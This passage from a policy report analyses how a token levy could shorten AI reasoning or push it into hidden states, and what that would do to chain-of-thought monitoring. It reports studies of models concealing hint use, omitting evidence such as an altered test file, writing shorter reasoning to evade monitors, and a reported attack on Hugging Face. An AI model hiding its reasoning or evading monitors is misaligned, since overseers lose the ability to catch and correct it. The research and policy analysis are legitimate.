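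Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

None of these experiments tests an agent that takes many actions over hours, the case that worries developers most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to use a standard test of hidden sabotage, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough. There also appears to be no public test that compares a leading model before and after length training.

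### What a levy-sized cut might cost

The earlier estimates of how much a levy shortens reasoning can be set against the ratings for GPT-OSS-120B. Its first 100 steps cut reasoning by 54% and the rating by 0.18. If smaller cuts cost proportionally less, the ratings would be:

| Levy | Estimated cut in reasoning | Rating, starting from 3.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 50 cents, $40 model sold by the token | 0.8% | 3.79 |
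| 10% surcharge, sold by the token | 6% | 3.77 |
| 10% of list price, subscription with a $5 running cost | 32% | 3.69 |
| Flat 50 cents, GPT-6 Luna | 37% | 3.67 |

These rough figures apply one model's results to others. The true losses would be smaller if early cuts mostly remove repetition. They would be larger for a developer that has already trained the repetition away, because the levy would then lead it to cut more important tokens. An average also hides the cases that matter most for safety, since a model could keep nearly all of its reasoning readable and drop only the line about the test file.

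### Evidence that shorter reasoning can be easier to monitor

Longer reasoning can make the evidence a monitor needs harder to find. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems under three limits on response length, then scored a monitor on it. The average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. On coding questions, it fell from 0.47 to 0.30. The longer limits gave slightly better task performance, but the researchers suggest they also encouraged diffuse, redundant reasoning.

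This result comes from one small model, and a length limit puts no pressure on answers that already fit within it. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's finding on effort, because Guan and colleagues varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much room a model had to reason during training. A developer that capped excessively long reasoning during training, then let the model reason at high effort when customers used it, might benefit from both effects.

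Clearer reasoning can also be shorter, even without a length penalty. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for faithful reasoning. The trained model wrote more concisely and changed direction less often, with fewer phrases like "Wait" and "Hold on". A levy, by contrast, would reward brevity whether or not the reasoning became clearer.

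### Why hard tasks may need written steps

Because a long enough calculation has to pass through the text, misbehaviour that requires one should leave a written trace.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this on 11 models from six families. The models answered science questions they could usually get right, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option directly, while complex hints had to be worked out. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the hinted answer is C.

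Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them at a rate above chance, by between 3 and 38 percentage points. The excess was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints the excess was at most 5 points, and models that did follow them wrote out the calculation. This agrees with an earlier study of Google's Gemini models. The models may have been unable to work out complex hints silently, or they may have been less inclined to use them, and the results don't show which.

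Xiong and colleagues found that their models were harder to monitor on harder questions, which seems to contradict this. But the difficulty in their study came from the question itself, whereas in Dhoot's it came from using the hint. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model unable to solve the question fell back on the hint without saying so. How easily a model can be monitored seems to depend on whether the misbehaviour itself requires reasoning, however difficult the task around it is.

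A hard programming task may need pages of reasoning, while altering a test file may need one line or none, which seriously limits monitoring under a levy. Guan and colleagues found truly unmonitorable cases in tasks where a model's tools had failed and it could simply claim to have finished. They think this is because such a lie takes no reasoning. Sabotage that has to get past several safeguards would probably need much more written reasoning, and a developer could not remove it without making the sabotage harder.

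The need for written steps should also limit how far a developer shortens reasoning, because accuracy eventually falls. GPT-OSS-120B's score on competition maths dropped from 78% to 59% after 200 steps of length training, and few developers could sell a model that had lost so much accuracy. But this limit may protect monitoring imperfectly, because training does not reliably remove only unneeded text. The penalty in that experiment applied only to science questions on which every sampled answer was correct, where the model presumably had text to spare, yet the model still became worse at maths problems it had not trained on.

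The limit also differs between models. Dhoot compared each model's accuracy with written reasoning to its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Models that could work out a hint without writing usually mentioned it anyway, and never concealed it more than 30% of the time. Because these models don't need to write about the hint to work it out, a length penalty could train them to leave it out with little loss of accuracy.

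Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture improve it further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of the same pattern. A levy that removes only harmless repetition from today's models' reasoning could, at the same rate, remove more important text from that of their successors.

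The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-deployment tests indicating that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it often wrote shorter chains of thought "that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", according to a system card quoted by the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI's safety overview for the model says that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

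### The cost of monitorability under a levy

A developer can also make a system easier to monitor by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and compared them at equal scores on science, maths and coding tests. In general, a small model at high reasoning effort was easier to monitor than a large one at low effort, though using the small model meant a small loss of capability. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

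The small model's extra tokens make it more expensive to run. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax", but "cost of monitorability" is less confusing in a report about actual levies. The company trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A flat levy raises this cost because it falls mainly on the model that writes more. The figures below are illustrative, and assume that both models do the task equally well:

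| | Small model, high effort | Large model, low effort | Extra cost of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30,000 | 3,000 | |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $15 | |
| Cost without a levy | 6.00 cents | 4.50 cents | 1.50 cents |
| Cost with a flat levy of 50 cents per million | 7.50 cents | 4.65 cents | 2.85 cents |
| Cost with a 2% levy | 6.12 cents | 4.59 cents | 1.53 cents |

The flat levy nearly doubles the cost of choosing the more monitorable model, from 1.5 to 2.85 cents per task. The 2% levy adds 0.03 cents.

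A flat levy can also change which model is cheaper. If the small model's price were $1.40 per million tokens, it would cost 4.2 cents per task, 0.3 cents less than the large one. With the flat levy, the small model would cost 5.7 cents and the large one 4.65. In this example, the levy reverses the order whenever the small model is cheaper by less than 1.35 cents. A percentage levy that applies to both models at the same rate cannot do this, because it raises both costs in the same proportion.

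Exemptions can have the opposite effect. Under Cuban's plan, if the small model were open-source and the large one were not, the levy would apply only to the large one. The gap in the table would then narrow to 1.35 cents, giving customers slightly more reason to choose the model that writes more.

If the law also counted tokens a developer processes for its own use, the levy would apply again when the monitor read the reasoning. That would add 1.5 cents for the small model and 0.15 cents for the large one. The gap under the flat levy would grow to 4.2 cents, not counting the cost of running the monitor.

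Time may matter more than any of this. At 100 tokens per second, the small model takes five minutes and the large one 30 seconds. If an employee paid $36 an hour is waiting, the small model's delay costs $2.70, so a levy of a cent or two will not affect the choice. The levy matters more for work that runs in the background, where people are also least likely to be watching.

Follow-up questions are a cheaper way to recover some of the lost evidence. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The replies helped less than the reasoning behind them. If the large model in the table wrote 2,000 extra tokens for one request in ten, the average cost under the flat levy would rise from 4.65 cents to about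 4.96, excluding the cost of processing the earlier text again. That is still well below the small model's 7.5 cents. OpenAI's results are preliminary, and a follow-up question comes too late to stop an agent that has already acted.

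## Judge whether reasoning would move out of text and into the network

A length penalty makes a model write less, but the model may then get more problems wrong. A developer that wants fewer tokens without losing accuracy can try making the network do more computation per token. The developer can feed the network's internal state back in place of a word, run some layers more than once, or use a larger network. Each of these can cut the token count by more than it cuts the computing bill, so each is a possible response to a flat levy.

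### Computing more while writing less

At each step, the network's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. An ordinary model uses this list to pick a token and passes on only that token, so most of the detail never reaches the next step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits, though no network could use all of them.

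Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without choosing a token at each step. The model writes an opening marker, then uses each final hidden state directly as its next input. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first layer without being turned into a word. After a set number of steps, the model writes a closing marker and answers in ordinary text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls methods like this horizontal because they produce internal thoughts one after another. Parallel methods refine a set of internal thoughts together, and vertical methods do extra work inside the hidden states without producing separate thoughts.

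Each internal step in Coconut runs the whole network once, so it takes about as much computation as a written token. Suppose 100 internal steps replaced the 1,024 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's sample request. The output count would fall from 1,186 tokens to 162, plus perhaps the two markers, and the number of network runs would fall from 1,186 to 262. If the model needed 1,024 internal steps, the output count would fall just as far, but the developer would save almost no computation. A levy on output tokens would fall by the same amount in both cases. H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data, and a developer could argue that a list of continuous numbers is not a discrete unit.

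Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, are the main vertical method. For example, a 40-layer network might run layers 11 to 30 twice for every token, so that the result from layer 30 returns to layer 11 before the model writes the token. The model then runs 60 layers per token instead of 40, which takes about 1.5 times the computation but no extra memory for parameters. A token meter counts each written token once, however many loops produced it, so the count falls only if the looped model needs fewer written tokens to reach its answer.

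Looping also increases the computation needed to process the prompt and generate the answer. In the sample request, if looping increased computation by 50% for each of the 1,261 tokens, the model would have to drop about 420 of its reasoning tokens (41%) before the developer saved any computation.

A larger network has a similar effect. More layers allow more successive steps for each token, and wider layers do more work at each step. The computation per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters used, but the meter again records one token.

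| Method | What a token meter records | What the computation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding hidden states back | The answer, plus perhaps two markers | About one written token's worth for each internal step |
| Looping layers | Each written token once | More per token, in proportion to the layers run again |
| Using a larger network | Each written token once | More per token, in proportion to the parameters used |

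### How it compares with written reasoning

On very small models such as GPT-2, methods that feed hidden states back into the model already match written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that earlier methods fell further behind written reasoning on grade-school word problems as models grew. The paper's own method, LOTUS, comes close to written reasoning on a model with 3 billion parameters. It cut thinking time by a factor of 2.5 compared with reasoning written as bare equations and by 6.9 compared with reasoning written in sentences, presumably because sentences contain more words that the calculation doesn't need.

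Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured the remaining gap between written and latent reasoning in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On the same kind of word problem, the version that wrote out its working got 61.9% right, and the one trained to answer immediately got 25.5%. Two latent versions, trained with methods called CODI and SIM-CoT, got 55.5% and 56.1%, keeping more than four-fifths of the gain from written reasoning. Written reasoning did not help on commonsense questions, where the model scored 68.3% answering immediately and 62.9% with written reasoning, with the latent versions in between.

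Training is harder because nobody knows in advance what the right hidden states are. With written reasoning, the developer has the correct text for every step and can train on all the steps at once. Coconut has to run its steps in order and trace each error back through all of them. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that this made training take about ten times the resources at just ten steps. The paper's alternative supplies the correct intermediate states during training, so the resources needed stay nearly constant as steps are added. On word problems, it was about 8% more accurate than Coconut but slightly slower, and 2.66 times as fast as written reasoning.

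Reinforcement learning is also awkward to apply to latent reasoning, because it needs different attempts at the same problem. A model that samples its tokens at random produces different attempts naturally, but one that feeds back a fixed hidden state repeats itself unless the developer adds randomness. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) adapts a standard reinforcement learning method to latent reasoning, and describes an earlier method that did better than imitation training on written reasoning while using shorter traces. So the gap is closing, but the results for LOTUS, CODI and SIM-CoT come from models far smaller than those leading developers sell.

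Researchers have tested looping at much larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) worked at Meta with networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. After training on trillions of tokens, a looped network did as well on reasoning tests as an unlooped one about twice its size that was trained with the same computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop the Loopies!* that looped models beat ordinary ones trained with the same computation at every size they tried.

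*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls controlled comparisons "more mixed". It cites a study in which more looping made models strictly worse at equal depth, once the researchers had chosen the best model size and amount of data for each. It also describes a looped model with 1 billion parameters, trained for about $1,500, that competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. These findings can both be true. An ordinary network of the same depth has separate parameters for every layer, so it can learn more but takes up more memory. Looping adds depth without adding parameters, which makes it most attractive to a developer that is short of memory or training text. It is also cheap to try, as the $1,500 model shows.

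Adding more loops does not keep improving results. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a coding model did best with a single extra pass. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that running such models for longer at the time of use gives unreliable results. *LoopCoder-v2* also found that looping and written reasoning together raised scores by more than their separate gains combined. It attributes this to the text breaking a problem into steps while the loop improves the work within each step. If that holds for larger models, a developer that adopts looping will still want a chain of thought, though possibly a shorter one.

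### Whether a leading developer has released such a model

GPT-6 Astra is the main candidate for a model that has moved some reasoning out of text and into the network. The Information first reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source. Jakub Pachocki did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4." The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no details of the network's design.

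Pachocki's figure limits how much necessary reasoning Astra could have moved out of text. A chain of thought of 1,024 tokens lets a model run its network 1,024 times in a row. A network twice as deep could run the same number of successive layers in 512 tokens, but it would still have to write those 512 tokens. Text that the reasoning doesn't need could shrink by more than half.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, according to the system card figures reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, doubts that looping is the cause. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens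 than Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

That explains shorter reasoning better than it explains why reasoning of the same length is harder to monitor. OpenAI's own comparison of small and large networks also found that the larger ones, which write less, were generally harder to monitor. But Raschka is right that nobody has shown looping to be the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Both changes could come from general capability as easily as from the design of the network.

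Some smaller looped models, including ByteDance's Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, have open weights. No leading developer appears to have released a model that replaces its chain of thought with hidden states the way Coconut does.

### Monitoring a model that does not write its reasoning down

A developer that gives up written reasoning can still use activation probes, as OpenAI already does. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested how well probes work on four versions of a small model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, trained with CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden states. CODI trains a model to match the internal state that a version reasoning in text reaches just before it answers. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each hidden state back into the written step it replaces.

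As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the monitor had to tell whether a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", had changed the model's answer. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present. The hints were always correct. A wrong hint would have made the test too easy, because a model that gives the same unusual wrong answer has almost certainly followed the hint.

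The published latent models did not follow hints on the maths problems. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. The researchers therefore trained every version further until it followed hints more than 90% of the time, and saved copies during training to compare models that relied on hints to different degrees.

The monitors tested had different levels of access. Some read only the model's text output, which for latent models is just the answer. Others read a translation of the hidden states, made with either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which shows which tokens a hidden state most resembles. The monitor with the most access was a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations as it writes the answer.

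The table gives each monitor's chance of scoring a case of hint-following above a case without it, where guessing would give 0.5. The new questions came from data sets the monitors had not trained on. Ferreira and colleagues report the scores on new questions and the change from familiar questions, and subtracting that change gives the scores on familiar questions.

| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Commonsense, familiar | Commonsense, new |
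|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, read as text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar maths questions, a probe on a latent-reasoning model did nearly as well as a monitor that read written reasoning. On commonsense questions, reading the reasoning hardly helped. The researchers conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text.

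They also found why the tasks differ. When a model followed a maths hint, its answer contradicted the last line of its own working 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it had not followed the hint. A monitor can easily spot that contradiction. On commonsense questions, a model can write a plausible case for almost any answer, and the mismatch rate was only 26%. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in the reasoning from a random question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

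If a levy moved reasoning into the network, outsiders would lose more than the developer unless they got access to the network too. A developer can train a probe on its own model's activations, but a customer or an outside evaluator usually can't see them. On familiar maths questions, someone who could see only text would go from 0.92 with written reasoning to 0.81 with CODI, while the developer could stay at about 0.9.

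The study is a weak guide to serious misbehaviour in a leading model. It tested one model with 1 billion parameters, using one type of hint and a behaviour the researchers had trained into it. Following a hint takes no planning, and a probe on the answer might not reveal a plan spread over hundreds of internal steps. The researchers also labelled the probes' training examples by running each question with and without the hint, which a developer often can't do for real misbehaviour. Some probe scores fell sharply on unfamiliar commonsense questions, with SIM-CoT's dropping to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

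The models also had no incentive to hide their reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade probes, and say that nobody knows whether hint-following would still be detectable in latent reasoning after reinforcement learning. They did not test looped networks. Their results are good evidence that a monitor can sometimes work without the text, but a developer would need to test its own models before relying on that.

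### Translating internal activity into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Investigators who don't yet know what went wrong need something closer to a readable account, and several tools are now designed to produce one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the second copy can rebuild it accurately, the description must have carried much of its information. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

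The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so in principle the two copies could settle on wording that allows accurate rebuilding but misleads a person. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods.

Anthropic's researchers have also improved the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that picks out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as early. But Ferreira and colleagues show that, on commonsense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder translated every hidden state into the same useless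 phrase beginning with "People".

Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has moved its interpretability team towards this kind of monitoring partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. A developer that gave up readable reasoning today would therefore replace a monitoring method that works fairly well with one that its own builders regard as a supplement.

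Translating internal steps into text also uses tokens. At 100 tokens per description, 100 steps would take 10,000 tokens, about ten times as many as the written reasoning in the sample request. A levy that counted a developer's internal use would tax these tokens too. A developer would probably translate only a sample of the steps and use probes that take little compute for the rest.

### When a levy would tip the decision

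The earlier redesign calculation showed that the levy matters most when moving reasoning out of text saves little computation. A short formula gives the range. Let c be the running cost of a million written reasoning tokens, and let s be the computation that latent reasoning needs as a share of theirs. Let k be everything else that the developer loses by switching, per million tokens replaced, including the cost of training, weaker answers and worse oversight. Without a levy, the switch pays if (1 − s)c is greater than k. A flat levy of t adds t to the saving, so it changes the decision only when

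1 − k/c < s < 1 − k/c + t/c

The width of this range is t/c, the levy as a share of running cost. The next table assumes k is 20% of running cost.

| Levy | Levy as a share of running cost | Switch pays without the levy if latent reasoning needs less than | Switch pays with the levy if it needs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 50 cents, running cost $5 | 10% | 80% of the computation | 90% |
| Flat 50 cents, running cost 50 cents | 100% | 80% | 180% |
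| 10% of a $40 list price, subscription, running cost $5 | 80% | 80% | 160% |
| 10% of revenue, customers pay the same per task | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Above 100%, the developer would use more computation than before to owe less tax. That could happen with a flat levy on a very cheap model, or with a percentage levy based on list prices.

The published methods mostly fall outside these ranges. If computation fell in proportion to thinking time, LOTUS would need 40% of the original computation for equations and 14% for sentences, and the thinking-states method would need 38%. The true shares may be higher because hardware can do much work in parallel. Even so, a method that performed this well on a large model would be worth adopting without a levy, unless k were very large.

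Leading developers have kept written reasoning, which suggests that k is large for them or that the methods don't yet work at their scale. If running a model costs $5 per million tokens, a method that needed 40% of the computation would save $3. A developer that declined to use it must put k above $3. A levy of 50 cents would lead it to switch only if k were between $3.00 and $3.50.

A levy is more likely to influence whether developers use looping or larger networks, because these methods cost more per token and may save little overall. Suppose a loop raises the computation for each token by half, ignoring the prompt. Without a levy, the loop must remove a third of the tokens to break even. With a flat levy of 50 cents, it must remove 31% if the running cost before looping is $5, but only 20% if that cost is 50 cents. For a network that doubles the computation per token, the levy lowers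 the break-even reduction from 50% to 48% at a running cost of $5, and to 33% at 50 cents.

So the levy would hardly affect the design of an expensive model, but it could noticeably change that of a cheap one. At a running cost of 50 cents, a developer might add a loop that removes a fifth of the tokens and raises total computation by 20%. This would use more electricity, when Cuban hopes for less. The model would still write out most of its reasoning, but it might omit the steps it handles internally.

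### What holds developers back

Part of k is the training cost described above. The rest comes from losing text that developers use every day, partly for debugging. Korbak and colleagues note that reading the chain of thought helps developers discover broken tests and other faults in their evaluations. Without that text, a good score can hide a problem. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed latent models through training and tested whether their answers changed accordingly when the reasoning path a problem required was changed. In some cases accuracy rose while the models became less responsive to those changes. A developer that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the models were depending less on the steps they were supposed to learn.

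Oversight is probably the larger part for the leading companies. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misalignment, "with significant compute cost", and for internal use it also monitors the chain of thought. It began doing much of this after its models attacked Hugging Face. A company that pays for this much monitoring evidently puts a high value on what the monitoring can reveal, and a 50-cent levy is small compared with the cost of another such incident.

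Reputation also adds to k. Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies following and going further. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that makes reasoning unreadable, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model.

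This restraint is voluntary, and it weakens if each company expects its competitors to abandon it. Once one developer has shown that looping works in a leading model, others can copy it with less research spending, which lowers their k. A levy would then reward every company that followed, and the reward would be largest relative to cost on cheap models. Developers that don't monitor their models' reasoning at all have the least to lose, since their k consists only of training costs and any loss of quality.

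## Choose between tokens, compute, energy, revenue and profit as the tax base

A government that doesn't want to reward developers for moving reasoning out of text can tax something other than tokens. By June 2026 some progressives were suggesting token taxes and an excise tax on the energy data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Other proposals would tax computation, revenue or profit.

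### Two tests and a worked case

A drafter can check how a tax base would affect monitoring by asking whether the tax falls when a model's written reasoning gets shorter or when the same computation moves out of text. If it falls in neither case, developers have no tax reason to change the chain of thought.

Suppose a company sells $20 million of contract reviews a year. Its models write 1 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of $5 million, and its other costs are $10 million, so its profit is $5 million. The company then redesigns the models to do much of their reasoning inside the network. They now write 80% less text and use 20% less computation, while customers pay the same. Computing costs fall to $4 million and profit rises to $6 million, before the cost of the redesign.

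The table compares five taxes, each of which raises $500,000 before the redesign. It assumes that electricity use falls in line with computation.

| Tax | Does it fall when written reasoning gets shorter? | Does it fall when the same computation moves out of text? | Tax after the redesign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, 50 cents per million | Yes | Yes | $100,000 | −80% |
| Computation, 10% of running cost | Yes | No | $400,000 | −20% |
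| Electricity, at a rate that raises the same sum | Yes | No | $400,000 | −20% |
| Revenue, 2.5% | No, if customers pay the same | No, if customers pay the same | $500,000 | None |
| Profit, 10% | No | No | $600,000 | +20% |

The token levy falls by $400,000. If the company had cut its text by 20%, the same as its computation, the levy would have fallen by $100,000. The company saves the other $300,000 by doing a larger share of its computation without producing text.

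The redesign saves $1 million a year in running costs under any of the taxes. With the tax saving included, it is worth doing if it costs up to $1.4 million a year under the token levy, $1.1 million under the compute levy or $1 million under the revenue levy. The limit is also $1 million under the profits tax if the company can deduct the cost of the redesign, because the government then takes a tenth of the net gain and the company keeps the rest.

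The revenue levy doesn't affect reasoning length here because customers pay for finished reviews. Where customers pay by the token, the levy works like a surcharge, and by the earlier formula, Amodei's rate of 3% would shorten reasoning by about 2%.

### What a compute levy still rewards

The earlier formula for switching to latent reasoning shows how a compute levy differs from a token levy. The symbols are the same: c for running cost, s for latent reasoning's share of the computation and k for the developer's other losses. If a compute levy adds u to the cost of the written tokens, it adds su to the cost of the latent reasoning that replaces them. Switching therefore pays when

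(1 − s)(c + u) > k

When latent reasoning needs as much computation as writing the reasoning out, s is 1 and the left side is zero at any levy rate. Under a flat token levy, the developer would still save the full rate on every token removed. The next table gives the largest share of the original computation at which switching pays, with k at 20% of running cost.

| Running cost per million tokens | No levy | Token levy of 50 cents | Compute levy that adds 50 cents to the same text |
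|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| 50 cents | 80% | 180% | 90% |

A compute levy can never make it worthwhile to use more computation to write fewer tokens, but it increases the reward for latent methods that save computation. If the original running cost were $5 per million tokens and a latent method needed 40% of the computation, as LOTUS might, switching would save $3.00 per million tokens without a levy, $3.30 with the compute levy and $3.50 with the token levy.

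A compute levy rewards brevity as much as a token levy of the same size. If either adds 50 cents to a running cost of $5, the best length for a model's reasoning falls by 6.2%. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) expect a similar effect from a tax on AI's electricity use, since a developer might respond by designing models that use fewer output tokens. Under any of these taxes, shorter reasoning can omit a line that a monitor needs, such as one about an altered test file.

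The compute levy adds less than a token levy to the cost of small models that reason at length. In the earlier comparison, a small model that was easier to monitor cost 1.5 cents more per task than a large one, and a flat token levy widened the gap to 2.85 cents. A compute levy that raised the same total from one task on each model would widen it to only about 1.74 cents, if prices are proportional to computation. The small model writes ten times as many tokens but uses much less computation for each one.

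A government that taxes compute could count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, or the hours each chip runs. The choice affects hidden reasoning, because a latent method that runs many steps in parallel may use fewer chip-hours for the same number of operations. A levy on chip-hours would then reward developers for switching to that method, while a levy on operations would not.

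Irwin and colleagues think FLOP taxes may be easier to audit than token taxes, and cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training. Europe's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both set thresholds in FLOPs. But those thresholds apply to training a model, whereas a levy would have to count operations every day across all the machines that serve customers.

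A compute levy would also fall on research. If it added 10% to costs, a university laboratory that rents $200,000 of computing would pay an extra $20,000, even though it sells nothing. Developers would pay the levy on failed experiments, safety tests and the monitors that read chains of thought. OpenAI's monitoring cost is already significant, and the levy would add to it. A government could exempt safety work, but officials would then have to decide which computation qualified.

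### Whether tokens track displaced work

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because they think tokens better reflect the economic value of the work AI displaces. In their example, a model needs F floating-point operations (FLOPs) to write 1,000 tokens of website code. The provider improves the model so that it needs only F/2. The website displaces as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax falls by half. They argue that a token tax stays the same because the model still writes 1,000 tokens.

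That is true of a flat levy, but they define their tax as a percentage of what the provider charges for tokens. At $40 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens cost 4 cents and a 10% tax is 0.4 cents. If the provider's computation halves and it halves its price, the tax also halves, to 0.2 cents, as it would under the FLOP tax. The tax stays at 0.4 cents only if the provider keeps its price the same and takes the saving as profit. The steep fall in prices that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate suggests that providers pass much of their savings on to customers.

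The example also leaves out reasoning. Suppose the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before the 1,000 tokens of code, and a later version needs only 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The total falls from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, so a flat levy on all tokens raises half as much tax for the same website. The objection to taxing FLOPs therefore applies to tokens too, unless the levy covers only the answer.

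None of the tax bases in this example measures the displaced work. If a freelance designer would have charged $500 for the website, neither the provider's 4 cents nor the token count measures that loss.

Irwin and colleagues also argue that token records could support a separate rate for each type of model, such as fine-tuned versions, in a way that FLOP records could not. They rate both taxes high for auditability, which seems generous to tokens because they call two of the three stages in their audit plan unsolved problems. They rate the risk of discouraging innovation as low for the token tax and high for the FLOP tax. Much of that difference probably arises because they would tax tokens only at the final sale to a consumer, whereas a FLOP tax would also fall on earlier development.

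One of those unsolved stages would weaken the incentive to use fewer tokens. To catch false reports, an independent commission would estimate the average number of tokens that each type of model uses per run, and charge a company for that average if it reported suspiciously few. But a company whose model really had become terser, or had moved its reasoning into the network, could also be charged for the average. It would then save nothing until the commission updated its figures.

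In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a Washington research group, object to taxing tokens because Congress would be taxing a measurement that private companies control. Compute is harder to redefine, since a company cannot reduce the computation its chips perform by splitting text differently.

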